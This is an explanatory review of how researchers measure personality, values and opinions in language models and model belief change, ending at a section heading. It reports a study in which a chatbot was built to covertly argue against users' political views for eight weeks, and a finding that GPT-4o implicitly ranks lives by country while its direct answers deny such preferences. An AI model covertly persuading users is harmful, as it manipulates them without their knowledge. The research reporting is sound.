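# Measuring Stable Traits and Modelling Belief Change in Language Models

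## What separates measuring a trait from modelling a change of belief?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from a large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. In the 2020s, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists began giving these models the questionnaires they give to people, including personality inventories, value surveys and opinion polls. Some want to know what leanings a model has. Others want a cheap substitute for human respondents, so they instruct the model to answer as a particular person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio who votes Republican.

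Most of this work records fixed answers. The model reads a statement and picks a point on a scale, and the researchers compare that point with some reference. In a newer line of research, the model also reads evidence or an argument, and the researchers either record its final answer or ask it to predict where a real person's answer ended up. Success at one kind of study usually isn't evidence of success at the other, though it is easy to treat it that way because both produce numbers on the same scales.

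### Terms

A trait is a disposition that should show up across situations and over time, such as extraversion. A value is a general priority that guides choices, such as security over novelty. A stance, or opinion, is a position on one statement, usually given on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A belief is something a person takes to be true with some degree of confidence, so one can write it as a probability.

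A belief, such as the belief that the earth is warming, is right or wrong. Coppock (2019) points out in *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book then in draft, that it is much less clear what it would mean for a stance, such as an attitude towards a policy, to be correct. This difference matters later, but in practice researchers measure both on similar scales, and the formulas below use b for either.

A belief update is the change from a person's initial stance to their post-stance, which they give after seeing new evidence or an argument. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) compute it in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* as the later rating minus the earlier one. Someone who goes from 1 to 3 on their five-point scale has an update of +2.

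Any of these measurements can concern the model itself, a character it plays, or a real person. For example, the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, includes the statement that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother without a job. If researchers give a model this statement with no further instruction, its answer is evidence about the model's own dispositions. The answer is a character's if they first tell the model to respond as a 58-year-old Baptist nurse from Georgia. Such a description is called a persona, and it can range from a few demographic facts to the transcript of a long interview. Making the model answer according to a persona, through a prompt or further training, is called persona conditioning.

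If the nurse is a real person and the researchers built the persona from her data, the model is serving as her digital twin. Researchers can then compare the simulated answer with the one she gave, and fidelity is how closely the two match. They can differ because the model's own leanings affect the character's answer, or because the persona description also fits many nurses who disagree. The model, the character and the nurse must also be kept separate when studying changes of belief, since an argument may change the model's own answer, or the character's, without having changed the nurse's.

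### Judging a score

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated or reworded. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the property it is named after. A program that ticks "agree" on every item gives perfectly reliable answers. If most of the items describe sociable behaviour, it also scores high on extraversion, even though it isn't sociable.

The validity of a change score depends on whether the argument caused the change. A person who rates the same statement twice may give different numbers because ratings vary randomly, or because the question itself made her think. Experimenters therefore add a control group, whose members answer twice but read or discuss something irrelevant in between. Random error is also larger for a change than for a single rating of a stance, because the difference between two ratings includes the error in both.

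People do not reproduce their own answers perfectly either, which limits how accurate we can expect a twin to be. For a set of twins built from interviews, Proma and colleagues describe checking how well participants replicate their own answers two weeks later. That rate is the human ceiling for the twin's accuracy. If people match themselves 80% of the time, a twin that matches them 72% of the time has reached nine tenths of the ceiling. A ceiling is harder to establish for belief updates, because people who have already read an argument cannot be retested on their first reaction to it.

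The no-change baseline predicts that every person keeps their initial stance. It can have a lower error than a model that correctly identifies who changed their mind. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and after an argument four of them keep their rating and one goes from 3 to 7. The baseline is wrong by four points for that person and correct for the others, so its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual stance, is 0.8. A model that predicts 6 for the person who moved, but wrongly shifts everyone else by one point, has an MAE of 1.0.

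A useful model of updating therefore has to beat this baseline, and evaluations should report the MAE alongside a measure of whether the model correctly predicts who changes their belief and in which direction. Testing the two abilities separately also helps. The HugAgent benchmark does this with one task on what a person currently believes and another on how that belief changes.

### Update rules

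Write b(t) for what a person believes at time t, and e for the evidence or argument that then arrives. An update rule is a function U that takes both and returns the revised belief:

b(t+1) = U(b(t), e)

A poll answer is an estimate of b at one moment. Modelling a change of belief means estimating U.

The best-known candidate for U is Bayes' rule. Someone gives a claim A the probability b(t) and then sees a piece of evidence. Let r be how probable that evidence would be if A were true, and s how probable it would be if A were false. The revised probability is

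b(t+1) = r·b(t) / [r·b(t) + s·(1 − b(t))]

The rule is easier to handle in odds: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio being r divided by s.

Coppock gives the example of a climate sceptic who reads a report that the earth is warming. The sceptic initially puts the probability that climate change is real at 1%. He thinks scientists would publish such a report with probability 0.99 if climate change is real and 0.98 if it is not. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, but his estimate rises only to 1.01% because he thinks scientists would publish the report almost regardless of the facts. Asking him about the climate would not have revealed this opinion of scientists.

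A coin gives a simpler example of the same gap between stance and update. Ann and Ben both put a coin's chance of heads at 0.5, but Ann holds this view loosely and Ben holds it firmly. The standard way to represent such views is the Beta distribution, Beta(m, n), which can be read as a memory of m heads and n tails and has an average of m/(m+n). Ann holds Beta(2,2) and Ben holds Beta(20,20). Each new head adds 1 to m, and each new tail adds 1 to n.

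Ann and Ben both put the probability of heads at 0.5, and they give the same answer next week or when the question is reworded. The measurement is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't distinguish them. Then they watch ten tosses, eight of which are heads. Ann's belief moves from Beta(2,2) to Beta(10,4), which has an average of 10/14, or 0.71. Ben's moves from Beta(20,20) to Beta(28,22), which has an average of 28/50, or 0.56. Ben would need to see a hundred tosses with eighty heads to reach 0.71.

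Asking them how sure they are would help a good deal for a coin, but it would not settle everything. Suppose Cat starts with the same loose Beta(2,2) as Ann but only hears about the tosses from a stranger, and counts each reported toss as a tenth of a real one. She adds 0.8 heads and 0.2 tails and reaches 2.8/5 = 0.56, the same estimate as Ben's. If both then watch ten new tosses with eight heads, Ben moves to 0.60 and Cat to 0.72. One observed update therefore narrows down U but does not determine it, and an experimenter who wants to know why someone moved so little has to vary the source as well as the message.

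In a series of experiments from the 1960s, which Coppock reviews, participants saw draws from one of two urns and judged which urn the draws came from. They consistently changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. The experimenters could conclude this only because they knew the correct likelihoods for the urns, which they wouldn't know for a subject like tax policy.

Another family of rules describes people who hear each other's opinions. In DeGroot averaging, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

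bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the trust that person i places in person j, and each person's weights, including the one on herself, add up to 1. Suppose two people start at 2 and 8 on a 0–10 scale, and each gives weight 0.7 to her own opinion and 0.3 to the other's. Their opinions move to 3.8 and 6.2 after one round and to 4.52 and 5.48 after two, and they converge on 5. The first round can agree with Bayes' rule if the weights reflect how much each person knows, but later rounds generally do not, because both people keep counting the same information as if it were new.

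As a description of people this has an obvious flaw. Any group whose members all influence one another, even indirectly, and keep some weight on their own views will end in full agreement, which real groups seldom do. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen repaired this with a pull back to the initial opinion:

bᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) bᵢ(0)

Here λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how open person i is to influence. At λ = 1 the rule is the same as DeGroot's, and at λ = 0 nobody changes their opinion. If the same two people have λ = 0.5, they settle at about 3.1 and 6.9, almost four points apart, however long they talk. A simulation with λ too high will show over-convergence, meaning that its people come to agree faster or more closely than real people do.

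Then there is motivated updating. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* defines motivated reasoning as an unconscious tendency to fit one's assessment of facts to some goal other than their truth, such as keeping a good opinion of oneself. In the political form, a person's predispositions affect how much weight she gives to new evidence. A simple way to write this is to add a factor to the odds:

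posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × M

M is 1 for someone with no stake in A and above 1 for someone who wants A to be true. If two people start at even odds and see evidence that counts two to one against A, the probability that the disinterested person gives A falls from 0.50 to 0.33. For a person with M = 3, the odds become three to two in favour of A, so the probability rises to 0.60. Political scientists call this shift against the evidence backlash, or backfire.

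The formula also shows why the theory is hard to test. An observer sees only the move from 0.50 to 0.60, and a Bayesian who honestly thinks the evidence favours A by three to two would make the same move. Coppock concludes that Bayes' rule can fit an update of any size in either direction if the likelihoods can be chosen freely, and that motivated reasoning can do the same if the goals can be chosen freely. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, try to distinguish the two using the order in which people receive information. Order should not affect any Bayesian's final belief, so eight heads and two tails take Ann to 0.71 in any sequence. But order may matter if news of a party's endorsement changes how people process later information.

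Researchers can also easily lose track of what e was. In 2006 the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported that students' views grew more extreme after they read about gun control. Coppock objects that the students chose their own reading. Supporters of gun control tended to pick arguments from the Democratic Party and Citizens Against Handguns, and opponents from the Republican Party and the National Rifle Association. Each student may therefore have moved towards what he or she read.

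### How much people move

Little seems to separate measuring a trait from modelling a change of belief over years. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts of how someone answers the same survey question repeatedly. Under active updating, each answer is the previous answer plus a shock that carries over into the next answer. Under settled dispositions, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a shock that then disappears.

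Answers can jump about under either account, so two interviews cannot decide between them. A third can. If a woman answers 2 in 2008 and 4 in 2010, active updating predicts 4 for 2012, and settled dispositions predict 3, the average of her past answers. Kiley and Vaisey therefore fit

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant and β captures how predictable people are overall. The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as settled dispositions imply, and climbs towards 1 if the latest answer supersedes the older one.

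They applied this to 183 attitudes and behaviours in General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which each adult was interviewed three times over four years. According to the summary in Vaisey and Kiley (2021), *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, there was no evidence of active updating for about 40% of the items and only weak evidence for most of the others. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, in public behaviour such as churchgoing, and on high-profile issues such as gay rights.

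The 2021 paper repeats the comparison with a different statistical method, applied separately to each panel, for a total of 536 cases. Settled dispositions fit better in 71% of them and active updating in 16%, and the rest are inconclusive. Among the items that appear in all three panels, settled dispositions fit better every time for 69, and active updating fit better every time for three: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it, so the method should find lasting change there.

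Neither method can show how many people made lasting changes, and random error in the answers looks just like a real change of mind that soon faded. The panels are also short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and contrasts these results with growing evidence that attitudes and values shift after major life transitions. Still, a digital twin will often predict a person's next answer better from the average of her past answers than from her latest one.

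Experiments detect short-lived changes in opinion that panels miss. In one that Coppock describes, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax and others did not. Among those who had not read it, Democrats and Republicans differed by over a point on a seven-point scale in a sample of about 1,000 people from an online labour market, and by about two and a half points in a sample of policy professionals. The article moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point in both samples. Coppock's 2021 draft assembles 23 such survey experiments. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022), the published book, concludes that partisans on both sides update roughly in parallel and that backfire is "rare to nonexistent".

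The usual effect is smaller than in the flat-tax case, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. This is consistent with Kiley and Vaisey, since an argument can change a person's answer today but have little effect on their answer in an interview two years later.

If Coppock is right, party, age and race help a great deal in predicting where a person starts but little in predicting how far an argument moves them. A persona made of demographic facts would be nearly useless for predicting that movement. But parallel motion is a claim about group averages, and predicting which individuals moved is harder. If Democrats move by half a point on average, they may all have moved by half a point, or half of them may have moved by a full point and the rest not at all.

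Two studies from 2026 measured how people's views changed after conversations with an AI. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from a set of 65 before and after a chat with one of six language models. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned policy topic, and the rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed policy, ratings on a 0–10 scale changed by an average of 0.94 points for questions about American politics and 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. These averages are, in effect, the mean absolute error (MAE) of a baseline that predicts no change for these participants.

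Not all of that is persuasion, because ratings that varied around a fixed stance with a standard deviation of 0.8 would differ by about 0.9 on average. The comparison with the travel group shows that discussing the policy shifted views. The participants' views did not converge; their standard deviation rose by about 0.1, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

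Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the net movement of opinion in the direction of the argument, so that random changes cancel out. They built a chatbot, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it, and for eight weeks had it covertly argue against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), and the open conversation moved it by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

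Differences in exposure explain part of the gap. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the topic, and when it did come up, the chatbot gave it a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Exposure does not explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Some of the rest may be due to the effect fading over time. The effect was 0.099 among users who had an opening for the topic in the last day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. However, Velez and colleagues found this pattern after the fact and warn against interpreting it causally.

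In a simulation, the choice of human comparison matters as much as the choice of update rule. A researcher who shows every persona an argument and records its answer immediately is simulating the open conversation. To predict the covert campaign's effects, the simulation would also need to model who sees the argument, how much of it they read, and how long they remember it.

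## How are traits, values and opinions measured in a language model?

Every update rule in the previous section starts from b, what someone currently believes, so researchers have to measure b before they can study how it changes. With language models, they do this in four main ways. They give the model a questionnaire, compare its poll answers with a population's, make it choose between outcomes, or examine what it writes for users. These methods turn text into numbers differently, and they don't all measure the same thing.

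### Personality and value questionnaires

A personality inventory is a list of short statements, or items, that people rate on a scale. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"), and a trait score is the average over the trait's 60 items. Value questionnaires work similarly. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a series of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each one is like them. The ratings give scores for ten values, such as security and power.

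Some items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with them counts against the trait. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote an inventory about chatbot behaviour. Two of its verbosity items are "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" and "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". A verbose model should agree with the first and disagree with the second, so Contreras scores the second as 6 minus the rating. A model that rates them 4 and 2 scores 4 on both. A model that rates everything 4 scores 4 and 2, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a program that ticks "agree" on everything no longer gets a high score.

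The simplest way to get a model's answer to an item is to have the model write it. Contreras put each item in a new conversation, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and told the model to reply with only a number. Each of 25 models answered each item 30 times, and a model's score on an item is the average of its 30 answers.

The other way is to read the model's probabilities. Before a model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token it could write. Researchers take the probabilities of the permitted answers and divide them by their sum, which gives a share p(k) for each answer k. The expected score is then

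expected score = Σₖ k·p(k)

Suppose a model assigns the answers 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The expected score is 3.63, while the most likely answer is 4. The average of 30 sampled answers would usually fall within about 0.2 of 3.63. For the seven models in Contreras's study whose probabilities were available, the expected score and the sampled average were almost interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.999. Many commercial models don't expose their probabilities, so researchers have to sample answers instead.

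Recording only a model's most likely answer discards how its probability is spread across the options. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) computes the expected value and variance of a model's answers to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with four answer options and no neutral one. A model that splits its probability evenly between options 2 and 3 has the same expected score, 2.5, as one that splits it evenly between options 1 and 4, but the variance is 0.25 for the first model and 2.25 for the second.

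A published score can also hide technical choices. The same answer may correspond to several tokens, for example with and without a space in front. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) adds up the probabilities of such variants, so an option with two variants at 0.25 each ranks above an option with a single variant at 0.40, even though a model that writes its most likely token would give the second answer. The paper also records the total probability of all the permitted options before rescaling. If that total is small, the rescaled shares describe an answer the model would rarely give.

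The best-known study of this kind, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), always gave the model a persona. It tested 18 models on two Big Five inventories, the IPIP-NEO and one with 44 items, and on 11 related tests. Each prompt told the model to answer in keeping with a short self-description, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. Combining 50 descriptions with five ways of introducing the item and five ways of presenting the scale produced 1,250 simulated respondents per model, each of whom answered 419 items. For Google's PaLM models, the study took the most probable answer option as the response. The other models had to generate one of the permitted answers. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

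Trait scores from the two inventories correlated at 0.90 on average in GPT-4o and in the largest PaLM model trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). In models without this training, the correlation was close to zero. The correlation is calculated across the simulated respondents, so a high value means that a description that raises extraversion on one test also raises it on the other. It mainly measures how consistently a model plays characters.

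Contreras instead asked models, without giving them a persona, how well each statement describes "your typical behavior", so his scores are self-ratings. He found five groups of statements whose scores rose and fell together across models, and named them responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The scores differed quite a lot between models. Verbosity, for example, ranged from 1.81 for GPT-5.4 Nano to 4.35 for Gemma 3 27B. But these self-ratings barely correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour (0.09 on average).

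### Opinion surveys

When researchers give a model a poll, they compare its answer to each question with the answers people gave and average the comparison over many questions, rather than adding the answers up into a trait score.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced an approach that later studies followed. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of the American public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. They gave each question to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They then left out the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This gives a distribution over the answers for each model, which can be compared with the distribution for the public or for a group.

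To compare the two they used the Wasserstein distance. If one imagines each distribution as piles of earth at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, this distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. The alignment between two distributions D₁ and D₂ is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W(D₁, D₂)/(N − 1)]

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of answer options. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

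The distance depends on the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a population answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always gives the second option has W = 1 and an alignment of 0.67, while one that always answers "not at all" has W = 3 and an alignment of 0.

Alignment scores can be high even when a model's answers contain no information about the population. If people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that gives every option a probability of 25% gets an alignment score of 0.83. OpenAI's small early model ada, which had no training on human feedback, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group from "very conservative" to "very liberal". The much more capable text-davinci-003 scored between 0.66 and 0.72. Part of the difference may be that text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on one answer. For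 example, it gave a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden.

Comparing groups is more informative, because it holds the spread of the model's answers constant. text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals (0.72) and furthest from the very conservative (0.66), while ada was closest to moderates. Santurkar and colleagues found more generally that training on human feedback moved models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly. On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

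Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA. It has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and values. They tested one model from Anthropic and measured its similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution Q, let M be the average of the two. Then

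Jensen-Shannon distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)], where KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)]

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. One question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If these were the only two options, the model's similarity to the United States would be about 0.55, and its similarity to Russia about 0.22.

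Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Asking the questions in Russian did not make its answers most similar to those of Russians. Durmus and colleagues also tried asking the model how someone from a given country would respond, but that measures how the model portrays a character.

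The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. In the example where everyone answers "a great deal", it gives both of the wrong models a similarity of 0, although one is one step away and the other is three. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not comparable, even though both run from 0 to 1. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which also ignore order. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) changes how the answer is read, using the probability the model assigns to each possible answer to a World Values Survey question. It averages the resulting distributions over several paraphrases of the question to reduce the effect of any one wording.

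All these surveys compare one model's uncertainty with the disagreement among many people. To match a public that splits 60 to 40, a model has to give the majority's answer 60% of the time, which a model with a firm stance of its own can't do. Santurkar and colleagues measure how well a model's default answers would serve as a sample of the public, or of a group within it, and say that they don't regard language models as having their own opinions.

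### Forced choices between outcomes

Forced choices make a model rank things, whereas a rating scale lets it agree that everything matters. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked the model which it would prefer. The model could reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always replies "A" counts as indifferent between the two.

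They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model prefers an outcome, to the choices. Because the choices vary from one repetition to the next, they treated the utility of an outcome o as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ² that best reproduce the observed choices. This is called a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone.

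Suppose outcomes x, y and z have means of 1, 0 and −1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose x over y with a probability of Φ(1), or 84%, and y over z with the same probability. It also predicts that the model will choose x over z with a probability of Φ(2), or 98%. If such predictions are accurate for pairs left out of the fitting, a single ranking describes the model's choices well. If the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no set of utilities can fit those preferences.

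Mazeika and colleagues applied this to 500 outcomes and 23 models. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to pick the most informative ones to compare. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one above.

The paper's most striking numbers are exchange rates. To get them, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of a good X, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve

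U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

One life in Japan is then worth the number of American lives that has the same utility. Since ln(1) is 0, that number is exp[(b_Japan − b_US)/a_US], which was roughly ten for GPT-4o. If someone asks the same model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference. These rates are sensitive to the gap between the two values of b, however, because the formula is exponential. With a_US = 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten, and half that gap gives a rate of about three.

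Forced choices without a persona measure the preferences a model states in response to hypothetical questions. However, one chart in the paper places both models and American politicians on a political map, according to their utilities for 150 policies. The politicians did not answer any questions themselves. Llama 3.3 70B played each of them, so the map compares the stated preferences of models with those of simulated characters.

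Later studies have reused the method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared every pair of 144 scenarios ten times, which took 102,960 queries. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models in four areas, including countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models would write better essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations if success brought about an outcome the models ranked highly. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the texts written for highly ranked outcomes in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

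### What models write for users

Researchers can ask a model about itself, using questionnaires and forced choices, or look at how it responds to ordinary requests. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, took the second approach without scoring any text the model wrote. They used an existing dataset of 104 real requests for advice or opinions, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires. A reply is tagged with a value if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with the reply.

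Song and colleagues then computed how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. A model's score for a value c is

score(c) = average over requests s of [average over replies r tagged with c of log P(r | s)]

where P(r | s) is the probability of the whole reply r to the request s. They ranked the ten values by this score and compared the ranking with the one from the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The average rank correlation was 0.31, whereas the 40-item and 21-item versions of the questionnaire correlated at 0.74 with each other. The method measures the model's tendencies in conversation, but only among replies that the researchers supply. When Song and colleagues mixed the five replies with ten that the model wrote itself, the likeliest of the five had a median rank of fourth out of 15, so the supplied replies were at least plausible for the model.

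*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied what Anthropic's model Claude wrote to real users. The study started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those in which Claude's replies were mainly factual, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each conversation and listed the values shown in Claude's replies, including values implied by how Claude framed a choice. For example, if a user complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversation in 98.8% of cases.

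Each value is measured by the share of conversations in which it appears. Of the 3,307 different values found, the most common were helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. Huang and colleagues also tested which values appear more often in a given task than their overall frequencies would predict. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events.

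These percentages reflect both Claude and its users. The labelling model was instructed to count a user's value as the AI's if the AI endorses it and helps the user achieve it, so the count for efficiency goes up when someone wants an efficient schedule and gets one. The percentages would also change if more people asked for relationship advice, even if Claude stayed the same. And they don't show that Claude expresses more values than its users do, because the labelling model could infer the AI's values but could list a user's only if the user stated them.

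To compare models, researchers need to give them all the same requests. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built such a set, *IssueBench*, from real user prompts. They searched 1.77 million prompts for requests for help writing about political issues, and replaced the issue in each request with a blank. This gave 3,916 templates, many with the users' typing errors intact, for writing such as essays, poems and raps. They also extracted 212 issues from the prompts and worded each in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. Combining every template, issue and wording gives 2,490,576 prompts. For their experiments, they used 1,000 templates and collected five responses to each prompt from eight models.

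Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated each response's stance on the issue from 1 (only in favour) to 5 (only against), with a separate label for refusals. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a text in favour for one against. Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a clear default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral wording get the same label.

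All eight models had a clear default stance on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212. It was neutral on 69 of these, in favour on 67 and against on 44. Some of these defaults are appropriate, since the issues include domestic violence and racial discrimination, but most of the 212 are politically contested. The models' defaults were also very similar. Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on 20 issues, and all eight were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. This agrees with OpinionQA's findings for older models trained on human feedback, although IssueBench measures the stance of texts that models write for users and OpinionQA measures answers to a poll.

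## Do the scores describe something stable in the model?

If a model really were extraverted, it would give similar answers when researchers reworded or reordered the questions, and its writing would look extraverted even when nobody asked about extraversion. Researchers have been testing both since 2023, and their conclusions range from "reliable and valid" to "largely a measurement artifact". Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers treat each character that a single model plays as a separate respondent, while others compare different models answering as themselves.

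### The case for the scores

The best case for personality tests still comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who judged the scores of their simulated respondents by the standards psychologists apply to tests for people. One standard is that items for the same trait should agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha measures this. For n items with an average correlation of r, it is roughly

alpha = n·r / [1 + (n − 1)·r]

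Psychologists usually accept reliability values above 0.70. A long questionnaire can exceed that threshold with weakly related items, since 60 items that correlate at only 0.2 give an alpha of 0.94. On the 300-item inventory, the instruction-tuned version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. The version without instruction tuning ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

Each trait score should also be distinct from the others. Serapio-García and colleagues required matching traits on the two inventories to correlate more strongly than non-matching ones, by at least 0.40 on average. The largest PaLM model (0.51) and GPT-4o (0.48) passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed (0.28) because, although its matching traits correlated at 0.84, its different traits also tended to rise and fall together. In the larger models, trait scores also correlated with scores on other tests much as they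 do in humans. For example, the more conscientious characters played by the largest PaLM model put more weight on achievement (a correlation of 0.74) and conformity (0.73).

Prompts could also set the traits. The researchers combined adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", which gave nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the level in the prompt and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. From the lowest level to the highest, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 in the largest PaLM model, but by only 0.78 in Mistral 7B Instruct. Four models then wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and software that infers personality from text rated the posts. The test scores and these ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

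These correlations, too, are across characters the model was prompted to play. The words "extremely talkative" in a prompt make the model both agree that it is the life of the party and write sociable posts. People take tests and write posts without such a prompt, which may be why their scores and posts match less well. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim of reliability and validity to "specific prompting configurations".

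Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, also reach a favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a 13-item survey about Amazon's product recommendations, which asks how useful and easy to use the recommendations are and whether the respondent will keep buying. According to the abstract, all four models generally met the validity criteria. However, Llama 2 failed one of them, with an alpha of 0.41 for the purchase items.

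This is weak evidence of stable attitudes in a model. To get different answers from the same model, Li and colleagues ran it 500 times, each time filling in a random answer to a random question and having the model continue from there. The runs therefore differ because of the random start and the question order, and a high alpha shows that the model continues a pattern already in the conversation. The models also differ from the 248 people who took the survey, for whom ease of use predicted buying intentions much better than usefulness did (coefficients of 0.65 and 0.22). In all four models, usefulness was the better predictor. Li and colleagues count the models as agreeing with people because every coefficient is positive and statistically significant.

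### Wording, order and conversation history

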